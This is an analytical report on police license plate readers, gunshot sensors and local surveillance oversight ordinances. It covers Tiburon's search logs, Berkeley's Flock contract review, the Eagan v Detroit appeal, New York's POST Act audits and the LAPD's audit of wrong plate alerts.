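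Local cameras can serve federal immigration enforcement through hot lists, without anyone running a search. Many Flock customers connect their cameras to the FBI's lists, and EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026) reported that one hot list in use across the country targets immigrants on behalf of ICE. A police department could refuse every federal request for access and still have cameras that flag cars on that list.

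### One town's cameras

Tiburon is a small, wealthy town near Mill Valley. It has eight Flock cameras, which replaced an older Motorola system in July 2025, according to the Town of Tiburon's *Automated License Plate Reader* page. The number of outside agencies that could search its data rose from 132 that month to 199 by March 23, 2026.

From July to December 2025, outsiders searched Tiburon's data 1.22 million times, or about 203,000 times a month, as The Ark found from the town's logs. The Ark gives no total for Tiburon's own officers, but two other Bay Area agencies have published theirs. The transparency page *Marin County CA SO* shows that the Marin County Sheriff's Office, with 31 cameras, ran 245 searches in 30 days. In East Palo Alto, which has 25 cameras, officers ran 1,140 searches in January 2026, according to Peardon (2026), in *Monthly Flock audit*. If Tiburon's officers searched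 as often as East Palo Alto's, the outsiders' share would be

$$\frac{203{,}000}{203{,}000 + 1{,}140} \approx 99.4\%$$

With the sheriff's figure instead, the outsiders' share would be 99.9%. Tiburon's officers would have to run more than 2,000 searches a month, or nearly 70 a day, to bring that share below 99%.

When AI surveillance is measured by searches instead of cameras, other agencies use the system Tiburon's council approved far more than Tiburon's police do. Their share of the benefit may be lower than their 99% share of searches, because most of those searches probably covered hundreds of networks at once and found nothing in Tiburon.

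The Ark also counted 16,029 searches of Tiburon's data that were linked to federal bodies, about 1.3% of the total. Two sheriff's offices, in Riverside and Orange counties, ran about 97% of them. Tiburon cut off both offices in early 2026, after The Ark's first report on the searches. Police Chief Michelle Jean objected that a federal agency's name in the reason field "does not necessarily indicate specific data is being shared illegally". Her objection is fair, because a local officer may work on a mail theft case without giving the Postal Service any camera data. The Ark's total is therefore an upper limit on the illegal sharing it could detect, but it leaves out any illegal sharing where the officer didn't mention a federal link in the reason field.

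### What the logs miss

About 20% of the searches in EFF's collection had vague reasons such as "investigation", "suspect" or "query". The Markup's *California police are illegally sharing license plate data with ICE* (2025) reported that about 64,000 of 491,000 searches (13%) in a Riverside County log covering roughly a month also had vague reasons. Any of these could have been a legitimate search by a hurried officer or a favor to a federal agent.

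A specific logged reason can also be wrong. One night in February 2026, a Tiburon sergeant ran 12 searches in half an hour and cited vehicle theft, but The Ark found no reports of stolen vehicles in Tiburon or Belvedere in the previous ten months. The sergeant may have been looking for a car stolen elsewhere. In other cases, the logged reason makes a search look worse than it was. After EFF asked police in Davidson, North Carolina, about a search labeled "Employment Background", the chief blamed a poor choice of words and said the officer had been investigating a possible violation of a protective order.

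Even an honestly stated reason for a search may be hard to interpret. Tiburon's police checked their logs for terms such as "ICE", "DEA" and "federal". The Ark, a newspaper, estimated that those terms would find only about 500 of the 16,029 searches it had counted, because its count included task forces in which local and federal officers work together. A small police department can't be expected to know the names of all these units in a state as large as California.

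The logs have also become less informative. Around December 16, 2025, Flock began requiring police in California to choose a type of crime from a menu and made the written explanation optional. It also blocked words related to immigration and reproductive health care from the reason field. The block doesn't restrict the search itself, so an officer who types "ICE" and gets an error can choose "burglary" and run the same search. Flock has also removed plate numbers from the network audits and replaced officers' names with codes, citing officer safety and the integrity of investigations. An agency that wants to know who searched its cameras has to ask the officer's department.

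Public attention seems to have influenced these decisions. Van Pelt reports in *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup*, on a site that campaigns against the cameras, that after activists published search logs, a Flock executive emailed customers to suggest temporarily turning off national sharing and said the company was working on ways to redact the logs. The menu helps somewhat because officers can no longer write just "investigation". But officers now know that reporters read the logs, and the system rejects the words that revealed many of the searches in 2025. Police may therefore still be running immigration searches even if none appear in California's logs in 2026.

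## Case studies and court rulings on oversight ordinances

The ACLU of Wisconsin counts 26 jurisdictions with oversight ordinances that follow CCOPS, the ACLU's model. The ACLU of Georgia says these ordinances cover nearly 18 million people, or about 5% of the country. The count may leave out the newest laws. Austin's council passed an oversight ordinance 10–0 in April 2026, according to *Item 29* (2026) on Y'ALL, City Hall, a site that tracks the council.

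Cities used to adopt these laws much faster. When Dayton and Detroit passed the 20th and 21st in 2021, Chad Marlow of the ACLU calculated that a new one had appeared every 2.67 months. At that pace there would now be more than forty.

### From impact report to annual report

Under most of the laws, a department writes an impact report and a use policy, an elected body votes on the purchase, and the department then reports every year on how it has used the system. The NACDL, an association of criminal defense lawyers, has summarized this sequence.

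Detroit put its oversight ordinance, *Ordinance No. 2021-17* (City of Detroit, 2021), among its purchasing rules. Judge Brock Swartzle (2025) set out the steps in *Eagan v City of Detroit*. A department that wants surveillance technology writes a specification report on what the technology does, why the department wants it, how it could affect civil rights and what will happen to the data. It must post the report on the city's website at least 14 days before any of the required meetings, where residents can comment. The council must then determine that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal will safeguard civil rights and liberties, and that the technology won't have "a disparate impact on any community or group".

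The last condition, read literally, would be hard to meet for gunshot sensors that cover only some neighborhoods. Detroit's council has approved ShotSpotter contracts three times since the ordinance took effect, so the condition's meaning probably depends on how a majority of the council interprets it.

Only a handful of cities have an advisory board that reviews requests before the council does, according to Southerland's *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance*. Oakland's law, for example, sends every surveillance technology to a Privacy Advisory Commission as well as to the council, as Nicole Ozer of the ACLU of California explained when it passed.

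DeGroff and Cahn (2021), in *New CCOPS on the Beat*, compared the 15 laws on acquiring and using surveillance technology that existed at the end of 2020:

| Provision | Laws that include it (of 15) |
|---|---|
| Written use policy | 15 |
| Annual report | 15 |
| Approval before acquisition | 14 |
| Lawsuits by residents | 10 |
| Ban on nondisclosure agreements with vendors | 4 |

The law without an approval step was New York City's POST Act, which only makes the police report what they have.

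Residents can usually sue only after telling the city about a violation and giving it time to fix the problem. Palo Alto's law rules out such suits altogether. Fidler (2020), in *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing*, read the minutes of council debates and found that the right to sue was often among the most contested provisions. It may also be the most important one when a city ignores the rest of the law, as Detroit's case shows.

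The laws also differ on equipment police already own. Fidler found that all but one of 14 laws let the council or another body review use policies for existing technology as well as new purchases. In Detroit, a department needs no new permission for a different make or model if it works much like a "previously approved" version, a phrase that later became a central issue in court.

Ten of the 14 laws specifically address federally supplied equipment, which police in Crump's cases had acquired with little local scrutiny. Far fewer address nondisclosure agreements with vendors, which can prevent disclosure of how a technology works in court, where a defendant might want to challenge its accuracy. Fidler counted three outright bans on these agreements, one fewer than DeGroff and Cahn, because Fidler reads Seattle's law as only making the agreements public.

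### What reviewers found

In September 2020 Fidler, a law professor, found signs of active oversight in seven of 14 places with oversight ordinances. Four were inactive, two had laws too new to judge, and public documents didn't show whether Nashville's oversight was active. Santa Clara County, Oakland and Davis had done the most. They had approved purchases or use policies, demanded changes to policies and completed their annual reports. Cambridge, Berkeley and San Francisco had only produced reports so far.

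The inactive places were Somerville, Lawrence, Yellow Springs and Palo Alto. They tended to be smaller, and Fidler suggested that their police might not have bought anything the law covered. Palo Alto has had Flock cameras since then, and records contradicted what its officials told the public about who could search them. So an ordinance doesn't guarantee that officials understand the system they approved.

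DeGroff and Cahn published their review five months later for the law firm Hogan Lovells and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group. They found that the laws seemed to have made police surveillance more transparent, at least at first. Cambridge's second annual report, for example, ran to 62 pages and covered more than 40 technologies, 26 of them used by the police, across 23 city departments. But many places made the documents hard to find, and some departments gave vague or boilerplate answers. DeGroff and Cahn also warned that the laws depend on outside groups with the time to read the reports and act on them.

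Both reviews were early and written by supporters of the laws. They mostly measured whether cities followed the procedure, not whether police ended up with less surveillance. DeGroff and Cahn called for research on that question.

Southerland, a law professor at New York University, studied oversight ordinances in Seattle, Oakland, Berkeley and San Francisco, using public records, news reports and conversations with people who carry out the laws. Southerland credits the laws with increasing transparency when police comply and giving opponents ways to limit or stop a technology, but also describes a "rubber stamp problem" and advisory boards that lack power and capacity. Apart from outright bans on particular technologies, Southerland found "scant evidence" that the laws had been central to stopping a technology. This low estimate is more credible because Southerland wants to abolish police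 surveillance technology and still recommends the laws as one tool for doing so.

### Signs of restraint

In July 2020 Berkeley's police chief issued a special order telling officers that the city's ordinance prohibited Clearview AI's face recognition software. Officers elsewhere had been using Clearview without their superiors' knowledge, so a written order probably made a difference. But the order enforced the ordinance's ban on face recognition, so it isn't evidence that reviewing purchases one by one has the same effect.

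Bans have gaps too. Of the 13 face recognition bans that DeGroff and Cahn listed, seven let police use results from others, such as a store or federal agency that runs the search and passes on a name. DeGroff and Cahn warned that if businesses do this routinely, police could use face recognition more than they did before the ban.

Oakland is the best example of a review that changed what police could buy. Its privacy commission rejected reports that lacked detail, and in February 2020 it asked for changes to a police report on emergency drone use because members thought the police had broken the ordinance. The commission discussed the drone policy at three meetings before the council approved it that December. The council limited the police to drones with the capabilities the policy allowed and barred them from spending city money on drones. That ban was odd because it left grants and donations,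 which tend to get less scrutiny, as the obvious ways to pay.

In Cambridge, the review led council members to ask better questions. In October 2020, a committee wanted yearly figures on ShotSpotter, including arrests, victims treated, and gunfire that people reported but the sensors missed. Similar figures would have helped Sacramento's council judge the thousands of alerts that came without a 911 call.

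Seattle, which passed the first of these laws, has continued to add cameras. In October 2024 the city approved an impact report for a pilot of police video cameras in three areas, on condition that the council evaluate the results in 2026 and 2027. The council approved more camera technology in September 2025, before either evaluation was due (Seattle City Council, *Council approves pair of public safety technology bills*, 2025). The ordinance led to the report, the vote and the planned evaluations, but it evidently did not require the council to wait for the results before approving more cameras.

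A police chief who expects a hostile hearing may drop a purchase before anyone outside the department learns of it. This could be the ordinances' largest effect, and voting records can't show it. Internal emails would be the best evidence, but the published reviews rely mostly on public documents.

### Laws that cities weakened, and what approval leaves out

New Orleans weakened its surveillance ordinance before passing it. The original bill would have required approval and reporting for surveillance technology in general. In December 2020 the council removed that process and instead banned specific technologies, including face recognition and predictive policing software. The ban restricts those technologies more than a review would, but police can acquire anything else without a special vote.

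San Diego adopted its ordinance in 2022 and amended it in 2024 through City of San Diego's *O 21762*. The vote was 6 to 2, according to Citizen Portal's *San Diego council adopts amended 'Trust' surveillance ordinance* (2026), an AI-written summary of the meeting that may contain errors. The amendments exempted some routine systems and databases that other laws already govern, and gave the city 30 days to fix a violation before anyone could sue for damages. The mayor's adviser said the changes preserved the ordinance's purpose while avoiding problems for city departments and public safety grants.

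Some residents asked the council not to exempt law enforcement databases, apparently including those of ARJIS, the agency that had brought face recognition to San Diego without a public decision. The police later gave them reason to worry about exemptions in general by treating Flock Nova as exempt without telling the privacy board.

Oakland had one of the most active review processes in Fidler's study, but the city still faced a lawsuit in November 2025 alleging millions of unauthorized outside searches of its Flock data. The council later approved a Flock contract 7 to 1 after a long dispute and significant amendments, according to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board's *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026). If the lawsuit's allegations are true, Oakland's review of the system on paper did little to control who searched it afterward. But the review gave the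 council a chance to change the contract, which a city without an ordinance might have renewed on the consent calendar.

### Four Flock products in Berkeley

In March 2026, Berkeley's police asked the city council to approve three additions to the Flock plate readers they already had: 16 fixed cameras, access to video that private camera owners chose to share, and drones. The police had prepared a report on each technology, as Berkeley's ordinance requires. The Police Accountability Board, a civilian body that advises the council, reviewed the requests and objected that nobody had assessed the four products together.

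On a shared platform, the software could identify a car by its plate, show video from nearby public and private cameras, and send a drone to follow the car, all on one screen. A council member might reasonably accept plate readers because they only record a car at certain points, and drones because they only fly to particular incidents, but together they could track someone across the city. A council that reviews one product at a time can approve every part of a system without considering what the whole system does.

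The same applies to the vendor. A single agreement would cover all four programs, and the board received it less than 27 hours before the meeting where members had to discuss it. It confirmed that the city owned its data and that Flock couldn't sell them. But the board also found several terms that none of the police reports on the individual products had disclosed:

- Flock could keep using anonymized data forever, even after the contract ended.
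- It could change the platform without the city's consent.
- If another company bought Flock, the contract and the data could pass to the buyer without the city's consent.
- Flock's liability was capped at the previous year's fees, roughly $65,000 to $80,000 per program.

Berkeley could end its agreement with Flock early only if the company went out of business or failed to fix a serious breach within 30 days. Flock could end the agreement if a scandal in Berkeley threatened the company's reputation. Sacramento, by contrast, can end its ShotSpotter contract at any time.

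The board believed that the clause on platform changes had let Flock turn on national sharing in Mountain View without telling the city. That is plausible, but the letter doesn't show that Mountain View had signed the same clause. The liability cap is a clearer problem. Berkeley's ordinance calls for legally enforceable sanctions for intentional violations, and the board argued that these would have little effect on a company whose liability was so limited.

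The board asked the council to delay its vote, commission an assessment of the whole system and require nine changes to the agreement. The changes included financial penalties for unauthorized access and a right to leave the contract on reasonable notice. The board also wanted the police to audit the access logs at least once a month. Berkeley had its own reason for this, because a police audit in July 2025 had found that outside agencies had searched its plate data using the terms "ICE" and "CBP" (Customs and Border Protection).

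The council followed part of this advice. It adopted the policies for drones, fixed cameras and private video but delayed the full agreement with Flock, extending the plate reader contract while the city sought competing proposals, according to Citizen Portal's *Berkeley adopts surveillance use policies, delays full Flock contract* (2026), another AI-written summary. The ordinance had given an advisory board the authority to review the contract, and the board found problems that were not in the required reports.

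### *Eagan v. City of Detroit*

Detroit's police began using ShotSpotter in parts of the Eighth and Ninth Precincts in 2020, a year before the city's oversight ordinance took effect. In 2022 they asked the council to approve two contracts, one to keep the existing sensors and another to put sensors in more of the city. The ordinance required the specification report to be online 14 days before the first meeting.

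| Date in 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June and July | A council committee considers the requests, with no report online |
| September 12 | The council president asks the police for the report |
| September 14 | The police chief gives it to the council but nobody posts it |
| September 20 | The full council discusses both contracts |
| September 27 | The council approves the extension, worth $1.5 million, by 6 to 3 |
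| September 28 | The report goes online |
| October 4 | The council discusses the expansion again |
| October 11 | The council approves the expansion, worth $7 million, by 5 to 4 |

Most of these dates come from the court's opinion. The first vote count is from Michigan Public's *"Playing games": Detroit City Council again delays vote on ShotSpotter expansion* (2022), the second is from ClickOnDetroit's *Detroit City Council approves contract to expand ShotSpotter surveillance technology* (2022), and the contracts' values are from Metro Times.

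Five residents and a nonprofit sued in November 2022 to void both contracts. A trial judge ruled for the city in 2023. The judge found that the city had not really hidden anything, since officials had discussed ShotSpotter at many meetings, and that the report had been online for 14 days before the October 11 vote. (It was 13 days, unless both the first and the last day count.)

On October 9, 2025, the Michigan Court of Appeals reversed most of this decision by 2 to 1. The city had argued that the ordinance didn't apply because the police already had ShotSpotter, which made it "previously approved". Judge Swartzle wrote for the majority that the phrase means approved under the ordinance. The ordinance didn't exist in 2020, so ShotSpotter couldn't have been approved under it then, and both contracts had to go through the full process. On the city's reading, police could have kept expanding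 any system they owned before 2021 without submitting a report on it. The court's interpretation may matter to other cities with similar clauses, although only Michigan courts have to follow it.

The majority also held that the 14 days apply to every required meeting, not only the final vote. Residents should have been able to read the report before the committee first discussed the contracts in June, and the city had therefore violated the ordinance "repeatedly". The court rejected the residents' claim that the report itself was inadequate. Some answers were brief, but they covered the required subjects, and the ordinance sets no standard for the quality of the answers.

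The court first had to decide whether the residents could sue. Detroit's ordinance doesn't give residents an explicit right to sue, so they had to show that the violation affected them differently from the public at large. The majority found that it did, because several of the residents lived in the Eighth Precinct, where the sensors were, and most of Detroit had none.

Judge Kirsten Frank Kelly's dissent in *Eagan v City of Detroit* (2025) rejected the argument that living near ShotSpotter sensors is a special injury. Kelly compared the system to a neighbor who hears a gunshot and calls the police. The dissent also reasoned that people from other precincts pass through the covered areas and that the city could extend the system to everyone. Kelly concluded that not seeing the report in time had harmed every Detroit resident in the same way.

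Kelly's comparison with a neighbor seems weak, since a neighbor doesn't listen around the clock or send recordings to a company. But the dissent points to a problem with the majority's reasoning. If residents can sue because the sensors cover only part of the city, they may lose that right once the sensors cover all of it. The most extensive systems would then be the hardest to challenge, at least in a city whose ordinance doesn't let residents sue.

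The residents won on the main question, but the majority wrote that "it is not at all clear that there is any remedy". The ordinance makes it unlawful for a department to acquire technology without following the procedure, but it doesn't specify what happens to the contract if a department does so. The contracts' terms also didn't appear to conflict with the ordinance, and the police had held meetings with residents that summer. But the court warned officials not to treat such safeguards as "mere technicalities". It left the question of a remedy to the trial court, along with the city's arguments that the residents had sued too late and that the city had already paid for and installed the sensors.

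The residents had cited cases about competitive bidding. In one from 1958, officials in a Michigan city negotiated changes to a construction project with one bidder, who lowered the price. The council accepted the new bid without letting the other bidders revise theirs, and the courts held that the contract was invalid. John Philo, a lawyer for the residents, told BridgeDetroit (2025) that there was a double standard, because a city can lose a contract for breaking its purchasing rules but not for breaking its oversight rules. Detroit's top lawyer, Conrad Mallett, said the ruling in the residents' case didn't stop the city from using ShotSpotter.

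The trial court doesn't seem to have ordered any remedy before the contract ran out. Kurrant's *Detroit City Council Extends ShotSpotter Contract Amid Cost and Privacy Debate* (2026), which is a news aggregator's article and not a strong source, described the case as still unresolved in mid-2026. The council voted on the nine-month extension on June 30, the day the contract was due to expire. All three members of its public safety committee had recommended rejecting the extension.

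Price seems to have influenced that vote more than the court ruling did. *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to extend gunshot detection tech* (Dailey, 2026) reports that council president James Tate had long supported ShotSpotter but voted no after the company refused to renegotiate. Angela Whitfield-Calloway, who had opposed the expansion in 2022, voted yes. The contract had only hours left and the city had no replacement, so it had little to bargain with. The police are now collecting proposals from other companies and want to extend gunshot detection to downtown and southwest Detroit.

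Under the court's reasoning, the 2026 extension probably needed its own specification report, posted 14 days before the committee took it up, because the city had still never approved ShotSpotter as the ordinance requires. Neither Dailey nor BridgeDetroit mentions such a report. Residents couldn't have learned where the sensors are even from a complete report, because the company doesn't tell the police. A deputy chief told the committee that knowing the locations would be "no benefit to us."

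Detroit has followed the ordinance more closely with other purchases. The city's page for surveillance reports, *City CIOGS Spec Reports and Documents*, lists reports from 2023 to July 2025 on bus cameras and fire department drones, among other things. Seven of the reports are from the police, but all three annual reports on the page are from the fire department. The police may publish theirs elsewhere.

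### Do the ordinances legitimize surveillance?

Some opponents of police surveillance think these laws do more harm than good. In their view, which Southerland describes in detail, an ordinance gives police a list of steps to complete and lets them answer later complaints by saying the community reviewed and approved the technology. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition and a group called Free Radicals have argued that transparency, training and oversight leave the larger system as it is. They would rather work to eliminate the technology than run a bureaucracy for it.

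In December 2025 the council of Ferndale, a suburb of Detroit, approved license plate readers from Axon on condition that the city also pass an oversight ordinance and an accompanying policy (Koury, 2026, *Ferndale continues work on government surveillance ordinance*). The promise of oversight may have helped the purchase go ahead by winning over members who would otherwise have voted no. Or a majority may have wanted the cameras anyway, and the skeptics got what protection they could.

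Detroit's plate readers also fit the objection. In 2023 the police posted a report on the technology with the approval of the civilian Board of Police Commissioners. The council authorized a $6.25 million contract with Flock the next year, and by April 2025 the city had at least 566 plate readers, 262 of them from Flock, according to BridgeDetroit. The ordinance didn't prevent this growth, but it would be hard to show that the ordinance caused it, because plate readers spread just as readily through cities without one.

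Southerland accepts much of the criticism, including that process and transparency can make a technology look more legitimate than it is, but replies that opponents can use the laws for their own purposes. They can learn from the reports what police have, and they can use the hearings as an occasion to organize. To make the laws more effective, Southerland proposes amending them where they fall short and giving a role to institutions whose interests are closer to those of the people under surveillance. These proposals are not evidence that the laws already work.

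The objection's claim that the procedure rarely stops a purchase fits nearly every case here, but its claim that official approval quiets the opposition fits Detroit badly. The council approved ShotSpotter twice in 2022, and in 2026 more than 100 people still submitted cards to speak at the meeting, many of them against ShotSpotter. Opponents had also won an appeal that depended entirely on the ordinance, without which they would probably have had no legal rule to accuse the city of breaking.

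### Comparing cities with and without ordinances

Fidler, DeGroff and Cahn, and Southerland studied only places that had oversight ordinances. None of them compared those places with similar cities that had no ordinance, before and after the laws passed, so their reviews can't show what would have happened without the laws.

A simple version of the missing study would choose a measure of surveillance, *Y*, such as the number of systems a city's police use. It would then compare the change in cities with an ordinance (O) with the change in similar cities without one (N):

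$$\text{Effect} = (Y^{O}_{\text{after}} - Y^{O}_{\text{before}}) - (Y^{N}_{\text{after}} - Y^{N}_{\text{before}})$$

If cities with an ordinance went from four surveillance systems to six, while similar cities without one went from four to nine, the ordinances would seem to have prevented three purchases per city.

It is hard to measure an ordinance's effect by comparing similar cities, because cities choose whether to pass one. Seattle and Oakland passed theirs after residents had fought police over surveillance. Those residents would probably have resisted new purchases even without a law, so a simple comparison would overstate the law's effect. A comparison can also make the laws look ineffective, because many of the cities that passed them are large, and large departments buy more technology. Detroit, for example, has an ordinance and hundreds of plate readers, while thousands of small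 towns have neither.

The laws also change what researchers can count. Cambridge's annual report lists more than 40 technologies, some of which might otherwise never have appeared in a survey or newspaper. A city could therefore seem to acquire more surveillance technology after passing an ordinance when it had only started disclosing what it already had. Researchers could avoid some of this error by using vendors' sales records or neighboring cities' search logs, which don't depend on local disclosure.

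Sharing networks also complicate comparisons between cities, because an ordinance in one city can affect surveillance in the others. If Berkeley refuses cameras, its police may ask a neighboring department to run searches on their behalf. If Berkeley buys cameras, police in other cities can gain access to them. Counting cameras would miss both effects.

Cities that nearly passed an ordinance would make a better comparison group, since their residents and politicians probably resemble those of cities that passed one. New Orleans, which dropped its approval process just before the final vote, could be included, although its bans would complicate the comparison. With only about 26 laws in the country, even a well-designed study might not be able to tell a modest effect from chance.

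## Audits and evaluations

In most cities with an oversight ordinance, the police write the annual reports on their own surveillance, and an audit lets someone else check. Some auditors examine whether police follow the rules, others look for false alerts or misuse by officers, and a few try to measure whether the technology solves or prevents crime. A good result on one question is weak evidence about the others. A department could comply with every rule while running a system that doesn't work, or recover many stolen cars with cameras that officers also use to track their former partners.

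### New York's POST Act

New York City's POST Act of 2020 has no approval step, so audits are its main check. The New York City Police Department (NYPD) must publish an "impact and use policy" for its surveillance technologies, covering what they can do, who may use them and what happens to the data. Before using a new technology, it must post a draft policy for 90 days and accept public comments for the first 45. An inspector general in the city's Department of Investigation must audit every year whether the police follow these policies, but can only recommend changes.

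In the New York City Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (2022), the inspector general explained that the first of these audits could not be properly carried out because the 36 policies were too general. Many contained the same boilerplate, which didn't make clear which outside agencies could get the data or how long the police kept it, so violations were hard to detect.

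The NYPD had mostly complied with the law as written, but the law required little. For example, the police had to discuss whether each policy, but not the technology itself, might affect some groups more than others. Only five of the 36 policies, including the one on face recognition, also discussed the technology.

The police had also grouped related tools under a single policy. They cited a lack of time, said many of the tools worked the same way, and argued that the law didn't require a full inventory. The inspector general objected that police could add a new tool to an existing group and start using it immediately, without public notice.

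The second report, *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024), covered five tools the NYPD had introduced in 2023. The NYPD had not written a new policy for any of them. It treated four as enhancements of technology it already had, which require only an addendum to an existing policy, and said an existing policy covered the fifth, a robot dog. The Legal Aid Society complained that the tools were new and that the public should have had a chance to comment.

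| Tool | What it does | Inspector general's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Digidog | Remotely operated robot dog | Needed its own policy |
| K5 | Security robot | Addendum allowed, but lacked health and safety information |
| StarChase | Attaches a GPS tracker to a moving car | Addendum allowed, but lacked rules for its use, among other things |
| IDEMIA | Compares fingerprints using a phone | Addendum allowed, but too vague on storing and accessing data |
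| Augmented reality app | Shows police data about the place a phone is pointed at | Addendum allowed, but too vague on storing and accessing data |

The inspector general agreed with the police that four of the tools were enhancements rather than new technology, so the police mostly prevailed in the dispute over public comment. A department can therefore acquire quite different capabilities without the notice that the law requires for new technology. Of these tools, only the fingerprint app is clearly AI surveillance, but the police could make the same argument about face recognition or plate readers.

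The third report, *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2024), found that the NYPD's drone policy didn't mention that some of the department's drones could fly autonomously, map an area in three dimensions or carry an attachment for breaking windows. The policy required a single technical unit to operate and supervise every flight, but several other units had been running their own drone programs. The inspector general couldn't tell whether the flights had followed the policy, because the police supplied flight records from only one bureau.

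NYPD (2025) accepted all ten recommendations in the drone report in a March letter. This was probably easy, because most of the recommendations asked the police to correct the policy, not to change how they flew drones. For example, the inspector general only asked for the policy to mention the other units, not for those units to stop flying drones.

The police had been much less accommodating about the first report, rejecting 11 of its 15 recommendations. Then in May 2025 the city council amended the POST Act. The NYPD now had to publish a policy for each distinct technology, keep track of the data it gave to outsiders, and audit its use of face recognition. By February 4, 2026, it had rewritten all its policies. The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2026) lists the results:

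| Status in early 2026 | 2022 report | May 2024 report | December 2024 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implemented | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Partly implemented | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Accepted but not yet implemented | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Under consideration | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejected | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| No longer applicable | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Most of this progress is on paper. "Implemented" usually means that the police added the missing information to a policy, not that anyone checked how officers behave. The police still refuse to give the inspector general the terms on data in their contracts with vendors, which is where Berkeley's review board found some of its biggest surprises. The inspector general published two investigative reports in 2025, but neither was a general POST Act audit, although the law requires one every year. (One of them did examine the policy for the NYPD's gang database.)

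### California's state audit

California has required police to have a privacy policy for plate readers since 2015. In 2020 the state auditor checked the police in Los Angeles and Fresno and the sheriffs of Sacramento and Marin counties. According to Maass and Tsukayama of EFF, the seven-month investigation found weak policies, a failure to conduct audits, and a risk that officers would use the data to monitor political rallies or immigrants.

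Los Angeles had no plate reader policy. Its police had stored more than 320 million images, 99.9% of which showed vehicles that were not on a hot list when photographed.

The state auditor could publish recommendations and follow up on them, but could not turn off cameras. The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) followed some of the recommendations. It now has a policy, and officers must take a two-hour course before they can search the data. In 2022 the department's own auditors found that it had failed to close inactive accounts, and an administrator now deactivates them every weekday.

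The state auditor had also told the LAPD to put data safeguards in its contracts with vendors. Six years later, *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), by the Office of the Inspector General of the city's civilian Police Commission, found that the department still hadn't done this for every vendor. Officers search the plate data from Axon's patrol car cameras through Flock's software, but the LAPD had no written agreement on how Flock should protect that data. A 2023 memorandum allowed Flock to use data collected through its service for any purpose. The LAPD's contract with Motorola was much stricter and specifically prohibited the company from giving plate data to ICE.

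The LAPD's internal checks were also limited. Its policy called for periodic audits of who had searched the data, but the department's auditors had produced only one report, in 2022. Technology staff reviewed search terms each month but did not formally document the results. They found no searches for "ICE" or "immigration" in July 2025. Fifteen other California agencies could also get the LAPD's plate data, and nobody at the LAPD regularly inspected their searches.

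### Los Angeles and the 161 wrong alerts

The inspector general also examined what happened after cameras in LAPD patrol cars flagged a plate. In August and September 2025, the department's cameras read about 210.6 million plates. The Axon cameras inside patrol cars produced roughly 50,000 alerts, covering 5,911 different plates. Many of the alerts were duplicates from several police cars at the same scene.

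| Recorded result | Number |
|---|---|
| No action taken, or nothing entered | 4,575 |
| Plate correct, but the action entered didn't match what happened | 1,182 |
| Vehicle turned out not to be stolen | 161 |
| Stolen vehicles recovered | 337 |
| Arrests | 74, from 68 stops |
| Pursuits | 9 |

These categories overlap, and the inspector general warned that the data were incomplete. Officers could select only one action per alert, and the software recorded "no action taken" if they selected nothing.

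In all 161 cases where the vehicle wasn't stolen, officers had confirmed that the camera read the plate correctly. The inspector general pointed to outdated records, since a car can stay on a hot list after police have returned it to its owner. Updating the lists faster would fix this.

Some news reports blamed the wrong company. The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026) described the 161 as cars that Flock had mistakenly flagged, although the alerts came from Axon's cameras. Straight Arrow's *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* gave Flock an error rate of 32.3%. That figure isn't in the audit's findings, but it is what you get by dividing the 161 wrong alerts by the total of wrong alerts and recovered vehicles:

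$$\frac{161}{161 + 337} \approx 32.3\%$$

This calculation leaves out thousands of alerts that officers didn't pursue. Using all 5,911 plates instead gives 2.7%, which is probably too low, because some of the alerts with no recorded action may also have been wrong. The audit doesn't contain enough information to calculate the true rate.

It also doesn't show how many of the 161 drivers police pulled over. 404 Media concluded that such mistaken stops are very common, but officers can sometimes catch an outdated record by checking it before they stop the car. The inspector general reviewed body camera video only for the 68 stops that ended in an arrest. In 46 of them, officers used high-risk tactics, which generally involve calling for backup and drawing their guns. Even if only a small share of the 161 drivers faced these tactics, those who were innocent would have good reason to be terrified.

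Other departments may have worse problems. An analysis by police in Roseville, California, found that 71% of their Flock alerts were wrong, according to an opinion piece on Common Dreams.

The inspector general's report, dated July 10, 2026, was well timed to influence contracts because the LAPD's memorandum with Flock had expired in June and its contract with Axon was due to expire on July 31. The inspector general recommended that the department suspend new cameras and contracts until it had heard from the public and reassessed its vendors.

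The LAPD announced that it would not renew its agreement with Flock because of a dispute over who owned the data. Less than a week later, it was renegotiating (Rogelberg, 2026). Many residents had welcomed the announcement, then learned at a July 14 police commission meeting that the department wasn't leaving Flock (Los Angeles City Council District 13, *What the Flock is going on with Mass Surveillance in LA?*, 2026). At the same meeting, the commission suspended the deployment of Flock cameras (*LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks*, 2026). It also required public input and its own approval for any new plate reader contract, with any company. The inspector general held a public listening session over Zoom on July 30 (*Public Listening Session*, 2026).

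On September 22 the commission voted 3–0 for a ten-year, $235 million contract with Axon. The contract includes more than 1,600 patrol car cameras that read license plates, along with Tasers, body cameras and AI software that drafts police reports. The commission voted separately to approve a free three-month trial of Axon plate readers on streetlights. *LA Council to Review New Police License Plate Camera Contracts* (2026) reported that the trial didn't need the city council's approval, and that the LAPD said it had strengthened its rules on keeping and sharing data.

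Los Angeles City Council members voted in early October to delay the police department's trial of automated license plate readers (*Los Angeles Delays LAPD License Plate Reader Pilot Program Over Privacy Concerns*, 2026). A committee then recommended vetoing the 30-camera trial (*Council Committee Recommends Against Proposed ALPR Streetlight Pilot Program*, 2026). On October 27 the council voted 9 to 6 for a veto, one vote short of the ten it needed, so the trial could go ahead (Rainey, 2026, *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program*).

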